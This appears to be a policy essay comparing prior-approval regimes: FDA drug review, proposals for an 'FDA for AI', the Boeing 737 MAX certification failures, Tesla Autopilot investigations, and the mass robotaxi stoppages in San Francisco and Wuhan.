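In 1992, Congress passed a law to speed up drug reviews. Drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines. Typical review times fell from over two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The extra reviewers seem to have been a clear improvement, but rushing them to meet deadlines does not.

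The FDA can also accept weaker evidence. Under accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a company can show that a drug improves an indirect measure, such as the size of a tumour, instead of proving that patients live longer. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. In the meantime, patients may take a drug that doesn't help them. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The confirming trial had failed by 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

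In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and there is no adequate alternative. It authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020 and reversed the decision in June, when the evidence turned against the drug. It authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine by the same route that December, months before full approval, but only after a trial of about 44,000 people. The vaccine's developers saved time mostly by overlapping the trial phases and manufacturing doses before they knew the results.

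### An FDA for AI

Several people want governments to approve AI systems the way they approve medicines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style process in October 2026, according to Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell also points to medicine, along with aviation. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but recommends that governments do a good deal of preparation first.

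In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, backed the idea, saying that future models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The technology industry and other White House officials pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order that followed in June made testing voluntary, and in July the outgoing AI adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

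The order's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. A writer for Just Security likes its plan for a government benchmark of dangerous hacking ability, which a compulsory review would need, but regrets that the review is not binding. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the order may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. It says companies had held back models although nobody knew what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. That is a serious objection to any approval system without a clear standard. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had the same problem, because "sound and fit for use" was not a clear standard either.

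Much of the medical system could carry over to AI. A regulator could put the burden of proof on the developer, inspect the test plan in advance, expand use in stages and keep collecting reports after launch. But a drug's composition stays the same for years, while developers may change an AI system every week. Approving every version could take too long, and if the regulator approved only the first, people would soon be using a version it had not reviewed. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers get approval in advance for specified kinds of update.

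A drug also has a stated use, which tells researchers what to test, whereas the same general-purpose model may write software and answer medical questions. Approval is easier when the job is narrow, and by May 2024 the FDA had cleared over 800 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *Certified Safe*. PYMNTS reported in *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency is considering testing whether devices built on generative AI can do their intended clinical tasks competently. The FDA has also suggested judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly calibrated rules would delay patients' access. A robotaxi with a defined service area resembles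 these devices more than a chatbot does, because its job is narrow.

Patients can usually refuse a drug, but pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the street with robotaxis. This strengthens the case for prior approval, since bystanders can't weigh the risks for themselves. Robotaxi trials also have to measure failures that affect many cars at once. One patient's side effects rarely cause another's, so 3,000 patients provide close to 3,000 separate tests. But 3,000 robotaxis on one network can all stop together, and a successful trial with 100 cars can't show how that would affect the city's ambulances. Each expansion would need its own test for shared failures.

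Faulty software can be much easier to recall than faulty medicine. In 1937 the FDA had to track down bottles in pharmacies, homes and even a graveyard, whereas a robotaxi company can remove a bad update from its whole fleet within hours. Quick recalls make it less dangerous to approve a flawed system, if someone spots the fault in time. They don't work for AI models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

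## The Boeing 737 MAX: approved, and still unsafe

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX passenger jet in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

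MCAS was conventional software, not AI. It followed fixed rules that engineers had written rather than learning from data. But it moved a large control surface without a command from the pilots, and it had passed one of the strictest approval processes in any industry.

The most detailed account of that approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA.

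### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, which dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. The existing engines had only 17 inches of clearance, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, the new engines tended to lift the nose.

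A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Pilots should feel the control column getting heavier as they approach a stall, but on the MAX it could get lighter. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle like the previous 737 so that pilots could switch without simulator training. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised all its options.

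### How one sensor could cause a dive

In the version that the FAA certified, MCAS worked like this:

1. A vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of the two.
2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, and the angle looked too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. The pilots could move it back with switches on the control column.
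4. When they released the switches, MCAS reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, it moved the stabilizer again.

Pulling on the column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels behind the stabilizer. The stabilizer is much larger, so if it tilts far enough, the elevators can no longer hold the nose up. Two uncorrected MCAS activations could move the stabilizer through its full nose-down travel, which was a little under five degrees.

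The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a miscalibrated refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. MCAS activated on the next flight, but a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings but not that they had cut the power, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

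The crew of Lion Air flight 610 took off on 29 October 2018. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it for several minutes, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa. The pilots followed the advice Boeing had issued after the first crash and cut power to the stabilizer's motor. But they were flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabilizer by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

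According to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*, Indonesia's investigators called the design and certification of MCAS "inadequate" but also found that maintenance crews had missed the bad sensor. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if they are right, an aircraft is badly designed if it needs near-perfect flying after one sensor fails.

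### How the flaw got through the safety assessment

Aviation regulators grade failures by severity. A "catastrophic" failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure may happen up to once in 100,000 hours. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. According to a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the lower rating let the company avoid more complex safety assessments (Insurance Journal, 2020).

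Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). That rate just meets the limit for a failure rated major, but it is 10,000 times the limit for one rated catastrophic, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out the single sensor. Two independent sensors would both be wrong in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, which is within the catastrophic limit.

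FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to this kind of fault within four seconds. In November 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, and no rule required it to. Boeing also hadn't tested in the simulator how pilots would cope with all the other alarms that a bad sensor could set off. (Carmakers rely on a similar assumption when they expect an inattentive driver to take over from driver-assistance software.)

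Boeing then made MCAS much more powerful. The original design could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS work at lower speeds too. Boeing didn't repeat its failure analysis, and it had already decided that repeated activations were no worse than a single one. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later said he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

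A few hours after that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the request was connected to the approval, but Boeing had a motive to downplay MCAS. In 2013 its staff had decided to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

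The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but didn't tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check, on its behalf, that designs meet its rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, but shortly before certifying the aircraft it let Boeing's own staff approve those too, handing over one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017.

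Some of these employees spotted the danger. In December 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, an adviser asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The House committee found that the employees didn't pass these concerns to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported "undue pressure".

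The committee called the result regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. In one of its examples, which involves a different aircraft, the 787, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wings from lightning and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. FAA specialists rejected the change in February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overruled the specialists a week later.

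But delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing said it had told the FAA about the expanded MCAS many times, and FAA flight-test staff did know about it, but the certification engineers did not. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) also describes how the agency relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. So even an FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing could easily have concentrated on the wrong systems.

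The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Two senior Republicans on the House committee had concluded the same from an earlier review, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, though they accepted that some assumptions needed re-examining. An aircraft could therefore meet the rules and still have a fatal flaw.

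There are also practical reasons to delegate. Manufacturers employ many of the people who best understand their aircraft. The FAA's acting head told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

### The decision to keep flying

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer. The agency deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft of the order. Canada was the only country to require extra crew training, according to Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020).

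In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019.

That decision looks less reckless when we calculate the risk for those few months. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At Boeing's delivery rate, an average of about 400 aircraft would have been flying between December and July, for a total of roughly 230 aircraft-years. The chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about 2.4%.

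However, the estimate assumed that only one crew in 100 would respond wrongly to an MCAS fault. Of the two crews that had already faced such a fault, one had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. If half of all crews would fail, the risk was 50 times higher, and the FAA should have expected about one more crash before July. Two flights are a tiny sample, but they were better evidence than an assumption that Boeing's own test pilot had already questioned.

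A later inspector general's review found that the FAA had broadly followed its process for assessing risk after a crash, though with some weaknesses, according to HSToday. The House committee could not find out which senior officials had seen the estimate. The FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's investigators that he wasn't familiar with the details.

### Grounding and redesign

By 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head said the agency's review of the data gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next day Boeing showed officials how closely the two flight paths matched, along with wreckage suggesting that the flaps had been up, a condition for MCAS to activate. The FAA then grounded the fleet.

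This reversed the burden of proof. Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe before it could be certified, but once the plane was in service, the FAA wanted data showing that it was dangerous.

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC San Diego. Boeing's redesign fixed the main flaws, and much of it resembled a version of MCAS that the company had already built for the KC-46 military tanker.

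| | KC-46 tanker | MAX, as certified in 2017 | MAX, after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Response to a persistent high reading | Moves the stabilizer once | Moves it repeatedly | Moves it once |
| How pilots overcome it | Pull back on the column | Use the trim switches each time, or cut the power | Pull back on the column |

Boeing said these changes, together with new manuals and training, would prevent another such accident. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The plane's original approval had relied on a wrong assumption about that reaction time.

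### What has changed since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made several changes that bear directly on the MCAS case:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the related safety assessments.
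- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work.

The FAA also uses expert panels to look for new technologies that could be catastrophic if they failed. It formed one for the MAX's return and another for the new Boeing 777X, according to Union College.

The law did not solve Boeing's manufacturing problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA capped production. A later inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how the agency oversaw 737 and 787 production, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

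After the crashes, the FAA took over the final safety sign-off for each new MAX. In September 2025, it started letting Boeing do some of these sign-offs again, with the two alternating weeks. Signing off individual planes is a narrower power than approving a design, but the change shows that the FAA still regards delegation as normal.

### Did prior approval fail?

One reading is that approval before use fails when applicants assess their own work, and the MAX case supports this. Boeing classified the hazard, chose the assumption about pilots, decided which changes to highlight and gave final approval to the safety analyses. Steamboat owners after 1838 had a similar advantage when they could look for a lenient inspector. Some American bills on driverless cars would allow self-certification, which would remove even the partial check that the FAA provided.

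The other reading rests on aviation's overall record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced a one in 13.7 million chance of dying per boarding in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968–77. On this view, approval works because it is part of a larger system in which investigators look into every serious accident and publish what they find, and regulators can ground a whole fleet.

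That record is strong evidence that the system as a whole works, but weaker evidence that approval alone does, since engines, training and air traffic control also improved. In this case, the rest of the system was slow to act. Boeing and the FAA knew within days of the Lion Air crash that MCAS was involved, but the MAX flew for another four months.

The first reading better explains how the flaw reached passengers. The second explains why there was no third crash, but not why the Ethiopian crash happened. Grounding the MAX in November 2018 would have been expensive for Boeing and its customers, but it would have done little harm to safety because airlines could have moved many passengers to older 737s without MCAS. Patients waiting for a new drug often have no such substitute, so the case for waiting was much stronger for the MAX. If the FAA had made Boeing prove again that the plane was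 safe, the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight would probably have survived.

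## Tesla's driver assistance: a person as the safeguard

Boeing assumed that trained pilots would correct an MCAS fault within seconds. Tesla relies on a similar assumption about ordinary car owners. Its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems steer, accelerate and brake, while the owner must watch the road and step in when the software makes a mistake. By October 2025, about 2.9 million American Teslas were equipped with Full Self-Driving, and no American regulator had approved it in advance.

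### What the car does and what the driver must do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes the two features that make up Autopilot in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights, so it can follow a route through a city.

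Tesla classes both as Level 2 systems, so the driver remains responsible for everything the car does. But the driver doesn't approve each manoeuvre, and can only interrupt one that has already begun.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. No standard tests whether Level 2 software drives well or whether people supervise it properly. NHTSA can investigate once the cars are on the road. If it finds a defect and the company won't issue a recall, a panel considers whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. In Europe, by contrast, the Dutch regulator was still reviewing Full Self-Driving in March 2026 before deciding whether to allow it, CBT News reported.

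### Why attention fades

Better software can make its supervisor worse. Suppose that a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. It will crash once per 100,000 miles. If an update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, the car will still crash once per 100,000 miles. (These figures are invented.)

Supervising is also harder than driving in one respect. A driver who sees a stopped lorry ahead just brakes, but a supervisor must also judge whether the car has detected it. The car usually has, so waiting a moment seems reasonable, but sometimes the delay leaves too little time to brake.

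In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo published a test-track study in which volunteers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the volunteers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have caught the problem.

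Complacency can also build up over weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Drivers whose car could both steer and control its speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small, but the direction of the change is consistent with the track test.

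### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a paid supervisor behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Supervisor |
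|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down, away from the road |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her previous movements each time | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but waits one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms | Looks up about a second before impact |
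| 0.2 | Starts to slow down and sounds an alert | Takes the wheel just before impact |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected her about 110 metres away. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 30 metres, so it had plenty of room to stop. Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and the company had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

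The NTSB blamed the supervisor, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. The supervisor later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

The car's two layers of protection, the software and the driver, weren't independent, because people stop watching when the software usually copes. Uber's engineers also counted on the supervisor to act during the one-second delay. Tesla's owners have the same job as that supervisor, but they aren't trained or paid to do it.

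### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, as Fortune (2024) recounts. Its staff eventually reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were too thin, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The remaining 467 had killed 14 people and injured 54, and fell into three groups:

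- In 211 crashes, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to hit less hard. All 14 deaths were in this group.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had turned off Autosteer by moving the wheel, apparently without realising it, and the car left the road.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the best evidence on driver attention. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could see how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

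The 82% figure shows that supervision often failed in just the cases where the car needed it. It isn't the share of all Autopilot users who are inattentive, because drivers who took over in time didn't crash and are missing from the sample. Late braking also doesn't prove that a driver was looking away, as the Volvo experiment shows.

NHTSA partly blamed Tesla's design. Autosteer resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering and then switched off, whereas rival systems paused and resumed automatically. This discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving. The switch-off also helps to explain the 111 crashes that followed an accidental override, because cruise control stayed on after the steering had stopped. The drivers in the crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that drivers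 could use so freely.

### A recall that took minutes to install

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. According to its recall report, quoted by webBikeWorld, Tesla did so "while not concurring" with NHTSA's analysis. The fix was a software update that added more prominent warnings, extra checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

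By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars without owners having to visit a garage, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But within five months of the recall, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) raised doubts about whether the remedy worked. Part of the fix applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's test centre could find no difference in when the warnings started.

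The agency also knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Nobody published how many miles those cars had driven on Autopilot, so it is impossible to tell from the crash count whether the update helped. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

The recall came 28 months after the investigation began. During that time Autopilot stayed on sale, and a driver in Warrenton, Virginia, died in July 2023 when their Tesla struck a turning lorry. The main weakness of after-the-fact control is that a regulator has to collect enough crashes to prove a defect, and may then have to start again to prove that the remedy was inadequate.

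### When the driver has no time

An attentive driver might have prevented many of the Autopilot crashes. NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving errors so sudden that even an attentive driver may not have time to correct them.

NHTSA opened that investigation in October 2025 with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, according to its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Some cars had driven through red lights, at least some of them after stopping properly. Several ran lights at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other cars had moved into lanes of oncoming traffic, sometimes with little warning. The agency wants to know whether drivers had time to respond. By December it had 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Faces Tough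 Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens*.

Another investigation concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, so Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras. The software therefore needs to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

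The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it the following June and started work on the update the next day. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to under-report such crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's title suggests that some Tesla staff saw a safety benefit in radar, which the company was removing, but a title alone is weak evidence.

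In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Individual deaths are harder to interpret. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and killed an oncoming driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's report to NHTSA listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described more such cases, again from heavily redacted records.

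However, a system can be reported as "engaged" without being at fault. Companies must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver had since taken over. In another fatal crash, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The redactions make it difficult for outsiders to distinguish such cases from those where the system was at fault.

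### Courts and advertising

Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers the car can't drive itself, according to ABC7 News' *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*. A Miami jury found in August 2025 that these warnings were not a complete defence.

The case concerned a crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

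Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report. That limit would reduce the total to about $172 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. Large awards give companies a reason to improve their safeguards, but this one came more than six years after the crash.

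In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla had misled customers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in its marketing. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days, then dropped the threat in February 2026 after the company changed its wording. NHTSA had also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it could lead drivers to trust the system too much. A better name is an easy improvement, but it probably does little for owners who have already spent months watching the car drive well.

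### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla's strongest reply is its crash data. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it and about one per 702,000 miles for American drivers in general.

Drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose every car, with or without Autopilot, crashes once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per 500,000 miles elsewhere. If Autopilot does 95% of its miles on motorways and manual drivers do only 30%, Autopilot will crash once per 3 million miles and manual drivers once per 680,000. Autopilot would then look more than four times as safe without having prevented any crashes.

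The researcher Noah Goodall tried to correct some of Tesla's earlier figures for this. Teslas on Autopilot appeared to have 43% fewer crashes than other Teslas. After he adjusted for the type of road, the advantage shrank to about 10%, and after he also adjusted for drivers' ages, Autopilot had about 11% more crashes. These corrections are rough because Tesla publishes so little detail. They show how easily the advantage can disappear, but they don't show that Autopilot is dangerous.

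The average American car is also a poor comparison because it is over 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Tesla usually counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas look more than five times safer even if they crashed equally often. Tesla may also miss some severe crashes, because a car can't send data if it has no signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

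NHTSA counted 467 crashes, but there is no reliable count of the miles driven. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. With those figures, broken down by road type, researchers could make a much fairer comparison.

### Removing the driver

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. By then the company had years of data from supervised driving, but those data measure the software and the driver together. Whenever an owner grabbed the wheel and prevented a crash, the trip was recorded as safe. To judge the software alone, a regulator would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. Crash statistics from vehicles that already run without a driver, such as Waymo's, don't have this flaw.

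In October NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes in a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles.

Tesla had certified the Cybercab itself, as it does its other cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announced an audit of the data behind that certification, including a check of whether Tesla had treated some federal standards as irrelevant to a car without manual controls. The agency opened the audit on the day the service started.

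## Robotaxi fleets that stopped at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxis rely on remote assistance when their software can't reliably determine how to proceed. This works if only a few cars request help at a time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many Waymo cars to request help at once that the company's staff couldn't keep up, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city. On 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, apparently because they had lost contact with the company's servers.

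The San Francisco cars were following a cautious rule that Waymo had given them. The Wuhan cars were probably following a cautious rule too, although Baidu has not explained what happened. An inspector could have tested any one of these cars on an ordinary day and found nothing wrong.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. Fortune reported that it affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns.

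Waymo's cars follow the same rule, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they have made the safest choice. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But requests for confirmation arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions. One resident counted five outside his flat. Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a report from a city hearing in March. If these stoppages all happened at dark signals, the cars made about one long stop for every four or five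 signals they crossed.

The number of different cars that stopped must have been much smaller than the number of stoppages. A car that waited at three junctions counts as three stoppages, and Waymo had only hundreds of cars in San Francisco at the time, out of just over 2,500 nationwide. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the hearing summary from San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, both count stoppages as vehicles when they refer to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

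Waymo paused its service that evening. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the mayor had asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. Waymo told the cars to pull over and park, brought them back to depots in waves, and resumed service on Sunday afternoon. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve (SFCTA gives 63) and two that emergency workers had to move.

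### What happened to the emergency services

At least three of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

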